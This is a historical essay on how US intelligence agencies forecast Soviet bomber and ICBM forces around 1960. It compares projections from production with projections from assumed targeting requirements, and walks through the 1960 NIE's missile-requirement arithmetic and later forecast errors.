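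When a rival cancels or replaces a weapon, the forecast for that weapon will be too high, even if the production figures are accurate. Parkinson and Potter consider this the main flaw in the February 1960 estimate. The agencies did not know that the Soviets had decided to limit deployment of their first ICBM, the SS-6. The Soviets kept testing it, and the analysts reasonably took this as a sign that they meant to deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was huge and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, and the Soviets were already developing the smaller SS-7, which had storable fuel and needed far fewer support facilities. According to the State Department text of October 1963, the Soviets had also curtailed deployment of the SS-8, and the near-term force was somewhat smaller than the agencies had forecast.

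An analyst can allow for replacement without knowing exactly when it will happen. The 1956 bomber estimate, reprinted by the CIA, already included a warning that the Soviets might change their production goals or concentrate on missiles instead. In 1961 the agencies expected a new ICBM in about 1963, and assumed that deployment of the old one would taper off as deployment of the new one increased. They left their total for mid-1964 at 200–400 launchers because they expected the new missile to make up for the old. A forecast for a whole class of weapons can still be right after a replacement, even when the forecast for each model is wrong. But it will be too high for a time if production of the old model stops well before the new one is ready.

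A new programme usually causes the opposite error. It has little or no output to extend, so a forecast based on existing production omits it or assumes it will continue at its low initial rate. In the CIA's *NIE 11-8-64*, the agencies judged that deployment of the second-generation ICBMs, the SS-7 and SS-8, had probably ended. After a pause, the Soviets had begun building protected single silos, probably for one or both of two new missiles still in flight tests. Production of the older missiles could not show how many of these silos the Soviets would build. To estimate that number, an analyst could count the silos under construction, assume the build-up rate of an earlier missile, or ask what the Soviets wanted the new force to do.

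## Projecting forces from assumed requirements

In Annex A of the NIE of February 1960, the same document that contains the plant schedules, American intelligence agencies asked how many ICBMs the Soviets would need to destroy American bombers and missiles before the Americans could launch them.

### From a purpose to a number of missiles

The calculation in the CIA document comes down to six steps:

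1. Choose the purpose of the attack.
2. List the aim points, meaning the places at which the attacker would aim missiles.
3. Fix the level of assurance, meaning the chance of severe damage that the attacker wants at each aim point.
4. Calculate the missiles needed on launcher for one aim point of each type, multiply by the number of such points, and add up the results.
5. Divide by the share of missiles fit to fire at any moment, which gives the number that operational units must hold.
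6. Add 15–20% for tests, training, major maintenance and ordinary losses, which gives the number the factories must produce.

The agencies worked through three versions of the purpose. In Case A, they assumed that the Soviets wanted at least 90% assurance of severely damaging the American bomber bases, unprotected missile sites and unprotected command posts that their shorter-range missiles could not reach. For mid-1961, these targets were 63 operational bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American long-range bomber force, nine missile sites and four command posts, for a total of 76 aim points. Severe damage meant that aircraft parked at an air base would need major repairs at a depot, or that missiles standing on their pads at a missile site would be knocked over.

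The agencies did not know exactly how accurate or reliable the Soviet missile was, so they used a "best" and a "worst" set of characteristics, taken from the two ends of their estimate. They concluded that Case A would require 225 of the "best" missiles on launcher, or 470 of the "worst".

The last two steps increase these numbers. If three-quarters of the missiles are fit to fire, having 225 on launcher requires 300 with operational units. Adding a margin of 15–20% brings the number produced to between 345 and 360. The agencies called this margin minimal, and used 25% when they forecast the actual Soviet programme. A 25% margin here would bring production to 375.

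### How many missiles for one target

The number of missiles per aim point depends on the chance that a single missile severely damages the target. To do so, it must leave the launcher, work in flight and land close enough to the target. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the missiles fall. The lethal radius, R, is the distance within which the warhead causes severe damage.

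If the missiles scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, equally in all directions, the chance that one lands farther away than r is e^(−r²/2σ²), where σ measures the scatter. By definition this chance is one half when r equals the CEP. The chance of landing outside the lethal radius is therefore 0.5^((R/CEP)²). A missile with a lethal radius of twice its CEP lands outside it only once in 16 attempts. The chance that one missile destroys its target is then:

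**p = reliability × (1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²))**

The target survives one missile with probability 1 − p, and survives n independent missiles with probability (1 − p)^n. An attacker who wants assurance A needs this to be no more than 1 − A. Taking logarithms gives the number of missiles:

**n = ln(1 − A)/ln(1 − p)**

The annex gives the missile's accuracy and reliability for each year but no lethal radius. The figures below use an assumed radius of 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) for every target in Case A.

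| Mid-1961 | "Best" missile | "Worst" missile |
|---|---|---|
| CEP (nautical miles) | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Chance of leaving the launcher | 85% | 85% |
| Chance of working in flight | 80% | 62% |
| Chance of landing within 4 nautical miles | 90% | 56% |
| Chance of destroying the target (p) | 61% | 29% |
| Missiles per aim point for 90% assurance | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Missiles for 76 aim points | 185 | 506 |
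| Agencies' total for Case A | 225 | 470 |

One independent check supports the assumed radius. The agencies also published the assurance that 140 or 200 missiles would give against the 63 SAC bases alone. For 200 missiles, they gave 95% with the "best" missile and 70% with the "worst", compared with 95% and 67% from the formula. For 140 missiles, they gave 85% and 55%, compared with 88% and 54% from the formula.

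The formula matches the totals for Case A less closely, partly because it calls for 2.4 of the "best" missiles per aim point and missiles have to be assigned in whole numbers. Two give 85% assurance and three give 94%, so a planner who insists on 90% has to assign three to each aim point. That makes 228, close to the official 225. The official figure of 470 is below the formula's 506, which a lethal radius of 4.2 nautical miles instead of 4 would explain but rounding would not. The agencies may also have used different radii for aircraft, missiles and command posts.

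### Assurance, accuracy and reliability

An assurance of 90% applies to each target separately. With 76 targets, an average of about eight would escape severe damage, and the chance of severely damaging all 76 would be less than one in 2,000. An attacker who wanted a 90% chance of severely damaging them all would need about seven of the "best" missiles for each aim point, or 530 instead of 185. Bombers from a few surviving bases could still devastate Soviet cities, so a Soviet planner might reasonably have cared more about the survivors than about the average.

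Each extra missile removes the same share of the remaining chance of survival, so the gains shrink quickly. One "best" missile gives 61% assurance, two give 85%, three give 94% and four give 98%. The number of missiles required is proportional to ln(1 − A), which is −2.30 for 90% assurance, −1.20 for 70% and −0.69 for 50%. An attacker willing to accept 70% assurance instead of 90% therefore needs only 52% as many missiles, and one willing to accept 50% needs 30% as many. The agencies reported almost the same reductions, to a half at 70% and a third at 50%. Raising the assurance from 90% to 99% doubles the requirement.

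Accuracy matters somewhat more than reliability in comparing the two missiles. Giving the "best" missile the accuracy of the "worst" raises the requirement from 2.4 to 4.9 missiles per aim point, while giving it the poorer in-flight reliability raises it only to 3.6. The lethal radius also has a large effect: 76 aim points would require 258 of the "best" missiles or 817 of the "worst" at a radius of 3 nautical miles, but 162 or 368 at a radius of 5.

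Accuracy matters far more when the target is protected against blast. If a warhead had to land within 1 nautical mile to destroy a missile site, the "best" missile would land close enough only 13% of the time. For 90% assurance, the attacker would need about 24 of the "best" missiles or about 87 of the "worst". When the lethal radius is much smaller than the CEP, the number of missiles needed grows with the square of the CEP, so halving the CEP cuts that number to about a quarter.

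These calculations assume that each missile hits or misses independently of the others. If Soviet maps put a base in the wrong place, or every missile had the same guidance fault, firing more missiles would help much less than the formula suggests.

### Changing the purpose

In Case B the Soviets also want to destroy the protected missile sites and the naval bases, with the same 90% assurance. For mid-1961 this adds only 22 aim points: ten naval bases, nine partly protected missile sites and three fully protected ones. But it adds 255 of the "best" missiles or 870 of the "worst" to the requirement. That is an average of about 12 or 40 missiles for each new aim point, compared with about three or six for each aim point in Case A.

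Case C sets a lower standard. It requires 50% assurance against fully protected sites and 70% against the others, and leaves out naval bases. The agencies also considered an attack on cities. They found that 25 metropolitan areas held about 35% of the American population and 60% of the country's defence manufacturing, and that the concentration fell off sharply beyond these. They calculated how many missiles would be needed for a 70% chance of detonating one over each area.

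| Purpose in mid-1961 | "Best" missiles on launcher | "Worst" missiles on launcher |
|---|---|---|
| One missile over each of 25 metropolitan areas | 50 at most | 50 at most |
| Case A: unprotected retaliatory targets, 90% | 225 | 470 |
| Case C: protected and unprotected targets, 50–70% | 230 | 500 |
| Case B: all retaliatory targets, 90% | 480 | 1,340 |

The figure for cities is easy to reproduce because a metropolitan area is so large that accuracy hardly matters. In mid-1960 the "worst" missile had a 48% chance of leaving its launcher and working in flight. Two missiles per city would therefore give about 72% assurance that at least one would work, and 25 cities would require 50 missiles.

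For a fixed set of military targets, replacing the "best" missile with the "worst" multiplies the number of missiles required by two or three. Changing the purpose from threatening cities to destroying every retaliatory base multiplies it by nearly ten with the "best" missile and by 27 with the "worst". Some of this increase comes from the lower assurance required for cities, but even at 90% assurance the cities would take only about 77 of the "worst" missiles. An analyst who knew the missile's accuracy perfectly, but not what the Soviets wanted it for, would still have a very wide range of possible force sizes.

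Analysts also cannot easily work backwards from a missile total to the purpose behind it. Case A and Case C imply different ideas about how to fight a war, yet their totals differ by only 5 missiles with the "best" characteristics and 30 with the "worst". Even an exact count of 230 launchers would not show which case Soviet planners had in mind.

Parkinson and Potter cite an internal CIA report from the weeks after the NIE, which found that the estimate was controversial mainly because the agencies disagreed about the Soviets' purpose. Some thought the Soviets wanted military superiority, others a high level of deterrence, and others a modest force while concentrating on space.

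### From a requirement to a forecast

None of the ICBM totals above became the official forecast. The agencies used them mainly to decide which forces were implausible. They thought 480 missiles by mid-1961 would take a crash programme, which would draw resources from other Soviet priorities and alarm the Americans. They saw no sign of such a programme. The Americans could also cancel much of the advantage by keeping some bombers in the air at all times or by protecting more of their missile sites.

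The agencies concluded that the Soviets probably wanted a force large enough for "a substantial deterrent and pre-emptive attack capability", which meant being able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. That description didn't include a number of missiles, so the agencies took their figure of 140 to 200 in mid-1961 from the plant schedules. They then used the requirements method to judge what such a force could do.

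The agencies' forecast for shorter-range missiles depended much more directly on requirements. They assumed that the Soviets wanted 70–90% assurance of severely damaging the Western air bases and unprotected missile sites within range. They calculated that this would take about 110 SS-4 launchers in 1960 and 150 from 1962. For the SS-5, with a range of 1,100 nautical miles, they calculated a need for about 100 launchers from 1961. They forecast almost exactly these numbers: 150 SS-4 and 100 SS-5 launchers by mid-1961. They then assumed three missiles per launcher, so that the Soviets would have some left for later stages of a war, and projected stocks of 450 SS-4s and 300 SS-5s.

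This forecast could be right only if the Soviets were planning around the assumed targets and standards. According to Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, they eventually built 709 launchers for these missiles instead of 250. He attributes the error mainly to American analysts misjudging how many weapons the Soviets thought they needed against targets in Europe and Asia. The analysts regarded these regions as peripheral, but Soviet planners saw hostile nuclear forces there, close to their own borders.

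### The case for starting from requirements

The best argument for the method is that it can give an estimate before a rival has produced anything. When the agencies wrote CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* in October 1954, they had conclusive evidence of Soviet interest in guided missiles and signs of a large research programme. But as they acknowledged a year later in CIA's *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs*, they had no firm intelligence on what specific Soviet missiles could do. The Soviets had no ICBM production line, so a projection from current output would have forecast zero ICBMs.

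The agencies nevertheless expected a Soviet ICBM, and Garthoff considers their estimates of its arrival fairly accurate. Between October 1954 and March 1957, they predicted that the first missiles would be operational in 1960 or 1961, and the Soviets deployed a handful in 1961. The estimates became less accurate after the first Soviet ICBM test and the launch of Sputnik in 1957, when the agencies predicted 1958 or 1959 instead.

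This success is only partly due to reasoning from requirements. CIA's *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (1957) describes firm evidence as still "extremely meager" in March 1957, nearly two and a half years after the first of these estimates. But analysts also knew something about Soviet engineering and had begun to receive radar data on missile tests. The November 1959 CIA estimate of Soviet missiles gave "considerable weight" to Soviet military requirements, but also to Soviet capabilities in related fields. The early forecasts were also accurate about a date, which is much easier to infer from a general aim than the size of a force is.

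A rival can also change weapons while keeping the same goal. Howard Stoertz, who worked on these estimates, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that analysts were convinced the Soviets wanted to be able to attack the United States. The missile tests of 1957 persuaded them that the Soviets had shifted their priority from bombers to missiles. An analyst who looked only at falling bomber production could have concluded that Soviet interest in long-range attack was fading. The analysts were right about the shift, but this did not tell them how quickly the Soviets would build missiles.

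The method is more reliable when analysts can infer the requirement from the rival's past behaviour. In the early 1950s the Soviets had a large force of Bull bombers, copies of the American B-29, and from 1954 they replaced them nearly one for one with jet-powered Badgers. The agencies inferred from this that Soviet planners wanted about 1,100 medium bombers for long-range operations, a figure that did not depend on an American list of targets. The agencies still had to decide how long the figure would remain valid, and they expected the force to shrink to about 800 by 1964 as missiles took over some of its work.

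Requirements calculations are also useful for warning, even if they are poor forecasts. A defender wants to know when a growing force will become dangerous, as well as how large it will be. The agencies calculated that 50 missiles would be enough to threaten the main American cities, and expected the Soviets to have that capability by the end of 1960. They judged that 1961 would be the Soviets' best opportunity to attack American retaliatory forces, because the Soviets could not have enough missiles in 1960 and the Americans would have many more protected missile sites after 1961. Extending a production rate would not have revealed either threshold.

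An analyst who works from assumed requirements risks believing in a programme simply because it would be useful to the rival. The agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviets were developing a ballistic missile that nuclear-powered submarines could launch while submerged. They assumed an active programme because such a system would be valuable, and forecast 14 submarines by 1964. They also thought the Soviets might already have decoys to help bombers get past air defences, because decoys were desirable and technically feasible. Both guesses may have been reasonable, but calculating the number of submarines or decoys more carefully would not have made either guess more reliable.

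### Would Soviet planners have made the same calculation?

The agencies acknowledged how much they had assumed. They wrote that Soviet decisions followed Soviet and not American ideas, yet they used American military planners' definition of severe damage. They did not claim to know what assurance the Soviets would want or how the Soviets would use their missiles. They wrote that Soviet planners, if they had made similar calculations, had "undoubtedly arrived at somewhat different numbers", but they thought the orders of magnitude would be the same.

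The agencies recognised that Soviet planners might expect their missile to perform better than the Americans thought, and so decide they needed fewer. But they suspected the planners would make cautious assumptions in such an important calculation, which would raise the number again. Missiles from earlier years might also be less accurate than new ones unless the Soviets modernised them, and an attack with a mixed force would take more missiles than the agencies had calculated.

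The list of targets is a separate problem because it depended on the Americans' own plans. Soviet planners had no detailed information about these plans, though the agencies thought the planners could estimate them fairly well from open sources. Between 1961 and 1963 the expected number of fully protected American missile sites rose from three to 90. As a result, the requirement for Case B rose from 480 to 1,630 of the "best" missiles, although the missile was supposed to become much more accurate. Even under the method's own assumptions, the figure for 1963 was too low, because it left out the new Minuteman missiles that the Americans planned to deploy in protected sites.

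A rival probably would not respond to such an increase by building more than three times as many missiles. The Soviets might have decided that destroying the American force on the ground had become impossible, and settled for a smaller force that could threaten cities. The agencies forecast only 350 to 450 missiles on launcher in mid-1963. If a higher requirement leads the rival to give up the aim, it can therefore be a reason to expect a smaller force.

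The calculation also assumed that every reliable missile would launch within minutes of the planned time and that the Americans would have no warning. The agencies could not quantify how unlikely this was. Attacks on bases and ports would also miss bombers that had already taken off and submarines at sea. Soviet planners who thought about these problems might have wanted many more missiles or concluded that no number would be enough.

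In August 1960 the agencies repeated the calculation for a new NIE. The State Department text describes the results as "too various to provide a reliable basis" for estimating how many ICBMs the Soviets wanted. The agencies still believed that the Soviets saw these missiles mainly as a means of deterrence, and of striking first or retaliating if deterrence failed, but they acknowledged that this did not imply any particular number. The Army added that practical difficulties would keep Soviet planners from trusting any such calculation. The agencies instead drew up three illustrative programmes, with 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963. Four of the intelligence chiefs each chose one of these as the most plausible, while three others, including the State Department's, expected a force between the two larger ones. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* describes analysts struggling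 for most of the decade to find criteria for measuring the growth of the Soviet ICBM force.

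## Why the two methods disagree and how analysts combine them

In early 1960 the American intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union had about 120 heavy bombers in service, but they disagreed about how many it would have in mid-1964. The main forecast in that February's National Intelligence Estimate was again 120, but Army intelligence expected 75 and Air Force intelligence 200.

### The bomber forecasts

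The forecasts differed mostly because the agencies disagreed about how long Bison production would last. The majority expected it to stop after another year or so. The Army saw output already falling, and expected the existing aircraft to leave service fairly quickly. The Air Force expected two or more a month for several more years, because it believed the Soviets required a larger force.

| Heavy bombers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 | Mid-1964 |
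|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army forecast | 125 | 115 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Main forecast | 135 | 150 | 140 | 130 | 120 |
| Air Force forecast | 135 | 150 | 175 | 200 | 200 |
| Later estimate | | | 170–200 | 180–205 (October) | 190–220 (October) |

The later estimates come from the CIA's August 1962 revision, from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1963) and from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (CIA, 1964). Like the 1960 forecasts, they include bombers that the Soviets used as tankers.

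The Air Force forecast came closest, with figures inside the later range on all three dates. The other two forecasts are too low each time. Garthoff, writing after the Cold War, puts the Soviet peak at 150 heavy bombers and 50 tankers, which also totals 200.

But the Air Force, though right about the total, was mostly wrong about which aircraft would account for the growth. Between early 1960 and October 1964, the number of Bears in service rose from about 40 to between 100 and 115, while the number of Bisons rose only from about 80 to between 90 and 105. The Air Force had expected the growth to come from the Bison. Two Bisons a month would have raised the force from 150 in mid-1961 to 174 a year later and 198 the year after that, almost exactly the Air Force's figures.

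In 1960 all the agencies believed that the Soviets had stopped building Bears after about 60 aircraft. In August 1962 they found they had undercounted and raised their estimate of the number in service from 55 to between 70 and 80, but still thought production had ended. By 1964 they had firm evidence that production had continued into 1962. The Army had projected a real decline in one aircraft's output into the future while the Soviets were still building another. Its method would have worked better with a correct list of production lines.

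Both dissents used more than one method. The Army also argued from Soviet intentions, since the agencies had agreed elsewhere in the NIE that the Soviets did not see building more of their present bombers as the way to meet their needs. The Air Force supported its view of the requirement by pointing to continued Bison production and the activity of the bomber force.

The Air Force made other forecasts from Soviet requirements, with mixed results. In 1960 it thought the Soviets needed a medium bomber that could make short supersonic dashes, and would probably have one in service by 1962. The majority considered this only possible. By October 1963 the Soviets had 40 to 50 such aircraft in their long-range force. The Air Force also thought that a few nuclear-powered bombers might appear by mid-1964, but none did. In 1962 it forecast ten supersonic heavy bombers for mid-1964. None had entered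 service by October 1964, when the Air Force thought one could appear by 1968. For the medium bomber, its one successful forecast, the Air Force could cite sightings of new types of bomber as well as Soviet requirements.

### The missile forecasts

The Air Force dissented from the missile forecast in the same NIE. It expected 640 ICBMs on launcher by mid-1963, while the main forecast was 350 to 450.

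The majority assumed that the Soviets wanted enough missiles for deterrence and pre-emptive attack. The Air Force thought the Soviets would feel they had enough for that by mid-1962 or earlier, but expected them to keep building. Soviet planners might worry that they had miscalculated how many missiles they needed, or that the West would attack before their deterrent could work. If Soviet leaders also meant to use the missiles for political pressure, they would have to reckon with a desperate American response. The Air Force concluded that only "decisive military superiority" would satisfy the Soviets.

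This argument gives a reason for wanting more missiles, but it doesn't lead to the number 640. The agencies calculated that the Soviets would already have needed at least 480 missiles in mid-1961 for a very high assurance of severely damaging the American missile sites and the air and naval bases, and that the requirement would rise steeply after that. The Air Force expected other Soviet weapons to do some of this damage, but did not calculate how much. The number didn't come from plant capacity either, because the agencies agreed that Soviet industry could build a force of that size.

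Both forecasts were far too high, since the agencies believed in October 1963 that only 105 to 120 launchers were operating. The Air Force therefore made the most accurate bomber forecast and the least accurate missile forecast in the same document, using similar reasoning about Soviet ambitions for both.

### Why the forecasts differ

Both sides in the missile dispute thought Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority, but they disagreed about how far the Soviets would go to get it. The majority expected them to avoid a build-up that might provoke an American attack. According to Garthoff, the agencies had all accepted in December 1958 that the Soviets were seeking clear military superiority "if possible". The majority dropped this judgement in early 1960.

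An assumed aim can also influence how analysts interpret the evidence. The Soviets tested few ICBMs during a long interval in 1958 and 1959. CIA, Army and Navy analysts thought the missile had unsolved problems, while Air Force analysts thought the Soviets had no problems left to solve and were already deploying it rapidly. An analyst who believes the rival is in a hurry can treat a low number of tests as a sign of success, and then use it to support a high production rate. The production-based projection is then no longer an independent check on the assumed aim.

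Between 1957 and 1961, British analysts estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately than the Americans did, although both worked from very similar, perhaps identical, raw intelligence. The comparison is close to an experiment, and different assumptions account for much of the difference in accuracy. But British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles were poor for most of the same period, so the British assumptions were not better in general. Analysts in both countries were also slow to change their views.

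Analysts also make errors by mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival thinks as their own side does. American bombers relied on refuelling in flight, so American analysts expected the Soviets to build a large tanker force. Garthoff reports a 1954 forecast of 850 tankers by 1959, made when the Soviet air force had no experience of refuelling in flight. The Soviets never had more than about 70.

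Mirror-imaging can also make an estimate too low, as it did for the Soviet missiles facing Europe and Asia. Garthoff adds that American analysts persistently underestimated how much air defence the Soviets thought they needed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), the Soviets spent more on integrated air defences than on strategic offensive forces from 1945 until the early 1960s, while the United States did the reverse. An analyst who assumed Soviet planners had American priorities would have expected too many long-range bombers and too few defences.

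Britain had a similar dispute in the 1930s over the future strength of the German air force. The British Air Staff assumed that the Germans wanted an efficient force and would expand no faster than they could train crews and organise squadrons, as British airmen would have done. Foreign Office officials suspected that Hitler wanted large numbers quickly, and the Industrial Intelligence Centre, a small government unit, studied what German factories could produce. In the historian Wesley Wark's account, the Air Staff's early forecasts were too low. Later in the decade, the British exaggerated what the German air force could do. The requirements method gave a low forecast when the analysts assumed a cautious rival, but it would just as easily have given a high one if they had assumed a reckless rival.

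Andrew Marshall and Joseph Loftus wanted analysts to study how Soviet organisations behaved instead of asking what a rational planner would want. They worked together at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. Loftus had come from Air Force intelligence and, according to The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, gave Marshall access to material on the Soviet arsenal that other RAND analysts could not see. According to the Washington Free Beacon, Marshall doubted that Soviet leaders made decisions rationally, as a unified group and from the top. American decisions emerged from bureaucratic quarrels that often produced merely adequate results, and he suspected that Soviet ones did too. On this view, an analyst should look at what each service usually buys, how long it keeps old equipment and how its budget changes from year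 to year.

The history of Soviet bombers gives this approach some support. When the Soviets replaced the piston-engined Bull with the Badger jet, they kept most Bulls for several years. The medium bomber force reached nearly 1,400 aircraft in 1957–58 before it shrank. An analyst who expected the same habit with heavy bombers would have doubted the Army's forecast of a rapid decline while the missile force was still small. The agencies concluded in the 1963 NIE that "no well-defined strategic concept" seemed to have governed the Soviet long-range forces. But habits help less in predicting a new weapon, which has no record of its own, and a leader can overrule an organisation.

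Agencies may also benefit from a particular estimate. Evidence of a large Soviet bomber and missile force strengthened the US Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. The missile dissent fits this explanation, but the bomber dissent was accurate, which is a reason not to reject an estimate because of who made it.

Garthoff gives another example of the services producing figures they could not support. In January 1960, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men. The American estimate was 4,325,000. When each US service submitted a new count for its Soviet counterpart, the total was even higher. CIA analysts then asked for detailed justification, which the services often could not provide, and the agencies accepted Khrushchev's figure as substantially correct. The error came partly from self-interest, but also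 from the Air Force having naturally paid more attention to aircraft than to men, and the Navy to ships.

The forecasts also diverge more as they reach further into the future. For mid-1961 the Air Force expected 185 missiles on launcher, within the main forecast of 140 to 200. Its figure was 35 above the top of the main range for mid-1962 and 190 above it for mid-1963. The Soviets could not change the size of the force much in the first year or so because they were limited to the plants and launch sites they had already begun. Over three years they had time to build more, so the forecast depended much more on how large a force they wanted.

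The agencies faced the same problem in October 1964. They expected the Soviets to have 250 to 350 launchers in mid-1965, probably near the low end, and could base this largely on construction they had seen. For mid-1970 their range was 400 to 700. They thought the total was likely to reach 700 only if the Soviets began rapidly deploying a small new missile in about 1967. They did not know whether such a missile was in development.

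The usual direction of error depends on the stage of the programme and on how well the analyst has judged the rival's aims:

| Situation | Extending present production | Starting from an assumed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A build-up is just starting | Too low | Can foresee the growth, but may expect it too soon |
| Production is levelling off | Too high | Too high if the analyst misses that the rival has enough |
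| A new weapon is replacing an old one | Too high for the old weapon, too low for the new | Often right about the mission, less reliable about the number |
| The rival's aims are more modest than assumed | Too high if the analyst treats capacity as output | Too high |
| The rival's aims are larger than assumed, or have no fixed limit | Too low once the rival adds plants | Too low |

Agreement between the two methods does not confirm a forecast, because both can be wrong in the same direction. At the start of a build-up, a low production rate and a modest assumed aim can both lead an analyst to expect a small force. Agreement is stronger evidence if the analyst estimated the rate without using the assumed aim.

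### Project Lamp and alternative forecasts

Some officials tried to improve how the agencies made these forecasts. Seidel's *Intelligence for Defense Planning* describes Project Lamp, which Robert Komer of the CIA started in early 1961. Komer brought in outside consultants, and Marshall, Loftus and G. E. Pugh wrote a report on using systems analysis in military estimates. Systems analysis meant comparing different forces by cost and capability. The agencies seem to have done little or nothing with the report, presumably because many senior officials were changing jobs.

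The Defense Department's new planners soon made very similar proposals. Charles Hitch sent the intelligence agencies a list of requests in November 1961, and Alain Enthoven repeated most of them in July 1963. They wanted forecasts that looked at least five years ahead, used numbers throughout, and matched the format of the department's plans for American forces. They also wanted analysts to estimate what each Soviet programme would cost and to consider what was known about how the Soviets replaced weapons.

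Hitch's most useful request was for a forecast of the whole Soviet military programme. He thought that analysts who estimated each force separately almost always overstated the total. Suppose a rival can spend 20 billion roubles a year on major weapons, and separate teams forecast missile programmes costing 9 billion, bombers costing 5 billion and air defences costing 10 billion. The rival could afford any one of these, but together they cost 24 billion. Either at least one forecast is too high or the rival is about to raise its spending by a fifth.

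Such a check is especially valuable for a requirements-based projection, which has no built-in limit on cost. In 1963 the agencies applied the same reasoning to the Soviet Union and judged that it would have great economic difficulty defending its main cities against missiles, competing with the Americans in space and building the largest attack forces in the forecast at the same time.

Enthoven asked for high, low and most likely figures for each force. He hoped this would draw attention to the whole range, and would persuade anyone who had to choose one figure to use the most likely instead of the most pessimistic. Seidel supported the request but pointed out that the agencies had often chosen figures to convey a general impression, and had never meant planners to use them in detailed calculations. Analysts would first need to make the figures consistent with each other, and even then the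 range might be too wide to help with a decision.

By August 1962, a joint group set up by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency was drawing up alternative forecasts. Its first report, in April 1963, described several forces that the Soviets might build over ten years and their costs. Enthoven called it one of the most valuable documents in the Pentagon. But the group covered only the years beyond the period covered by the NIEs, so planners still lacked comparable alternatives for the nearer years.

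The October 1963 NIE shows how presenting alternatives can make an assumption about motive easier to see. The agencies forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1969 and gave a possible motive for each end of the range. A force of 400, with more of its missiles in protected sites, would fit a Soviet effort to keep a credible deterrent while spending more on the civilian economy or other programmes. A force of 700 might also reflect a wish to be better placed to strike first if a Western attack seemed unavoidable. A reader who doubted the first-strike motive could give less weight to the high figure. The agencies added that other totals within the range were equally possible, so the motives explained the range only loosely.

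### Hedging towards the worst case

Garthoff also criticises analysts for often responding to uncertainty by shifting their estimates towards the worst case that still seemed plausible. They reasoned that underestimating the most threatening Soviet force could lead to disaster, while overestimating it would only lead the United States to buy more protection than it needed.

Planners may have good reason to prepare for more than the likely threat, but Garthoff thought policymakers should make that decision. Analysts who hedged the estimate had partly made it for them, and a policymaker who then added a safety margin would unknowingly be adding a second one.

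Small adjustments can also combine into a large one. An analyst who forecasts the number of missiles on launchers might multiply a monthly production rate by the number of months, the share of missiles that reach operational units, and the share of those that are fit to fire. If the analyst raises all four figures by 20% to be safe, the forecast more than doubles, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 2.07. A reader who sees only the final number cannot remove these adjustments.

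Garthoff also doubted that an overestimate led only to extra insurance. Soviet leaders could react to weapons that the United States had bought because of an exaggerated estimate. Analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed and rarely considered this possibility.

Assuming that a rival always reacts can be just as misleading. The Strategy Bridge criticises Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, for believing that American force planning drove Soviet decisions, and says Soviet behaviour repeatedly defied such expectations. Analysts need evidence to judge whether a rival responds to their own country's programmes, such as whether its construction speeds up after their country announces a new deployment. They can give the most likely forecast and the worst plausible case separately, and say whether either depends on such a reaction.

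### Combining the methods in one forecast

An analyst can use production to calculate the most a rival could have by a given date, and requirements to judge whether it has a reason to build that many. The bomber forecast of 1960 shows how this would work:

1. **Calculate the ceiling.** Start with the 120 heavy bombers in service and add two Bisons a month for the 54 months to mid-1964. This gives 228 before losses. The analyst should also allow for production lines that may be active without anyone knowing, or could reopen. One Bear a month for three years would raise the ceiling to 264.
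2. **Test the motive.** List the reasons for building towards the ceiling and the reasons for stopping short. Bombers could carry heavier loads than missiles, deliver them more accurately and attack targets whose location was uncertain. But American air defences were improving, and the Soviets expected their missiles to take over much of the work. These arguments favour keeping a substantial force and leave its exact size open.
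3. **Report the range and its reasons.** Give a most likely figure with a low and a high one, and state which assumptions about production and motive lead to each. All three of the 1960 forecasts were below the ceiling, so production alone could not rule out any of them.
4. **Name the observation that would overturn each figure.** Include a date by which someone could make it.

The Army expected 100 bombers in mid-1962, so analysts could have tested its forecast with a count then. That summer's estimate of 170 to 200 was enough to reject it. To test the Air Force's forecast, they could have watched for Bison production to end in 1961 with no new aircraft at the Bear plant. If they had watched only the Bison plant, they would have rejected a total that turned out to be about right.

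Some tests can settle a question before the forecast date. In 1964 the agencies thought they would probably see signs of a new Soviet heavy bomber one to three years before it entered service. The Air Force expected such a bomber by 1968. If analysts had seen no sign of one by the end of 1967, they would have had good reason to drop it from the forecast for 1968, whatever they believed about the Soviet requirement.

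Analysts could also test the missile forecast early. To go from 385 missiles on launcher in mid-1962 to 640 a year later, the Soviets would have had to finish 255 launchers, or about 21 a month. If each took six to nine months to build, roughly 130 to 190 would have been under construction at any time. If each took 18 months or more, as the agencies came to believe in 1961, the Soviets would have had to begin all 255 by the end of that year. Good photographs showing far fewer launchers under construction would have been enough to reject the forecast, even if Soviet leaders did want decisive superiority.

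Sometimes the ceiling and the count of new construction both rise while the rival's motive remains unclear. According to Garthoff, the agencies raised their forecast for medium- and intermediate-range missiles from 250 launchers in 1960 to between 700 and 750 in 1963, as they found more sites. In the October 1963 NIE, reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States, they acknowledged that they still had difficulty understanding why the Soviets wanted so many, but they had identified about 675 launch positions by then and kept the higher forecast.

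## How Cold War forecasts compared with what was built

Dividing a forecast by what the rival later built gives a score. A score of 2 means the forecast was twice the real force, and 0.5 means half. American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs scored far above 1 at the start of the 1960s and well below 1 a few years later.

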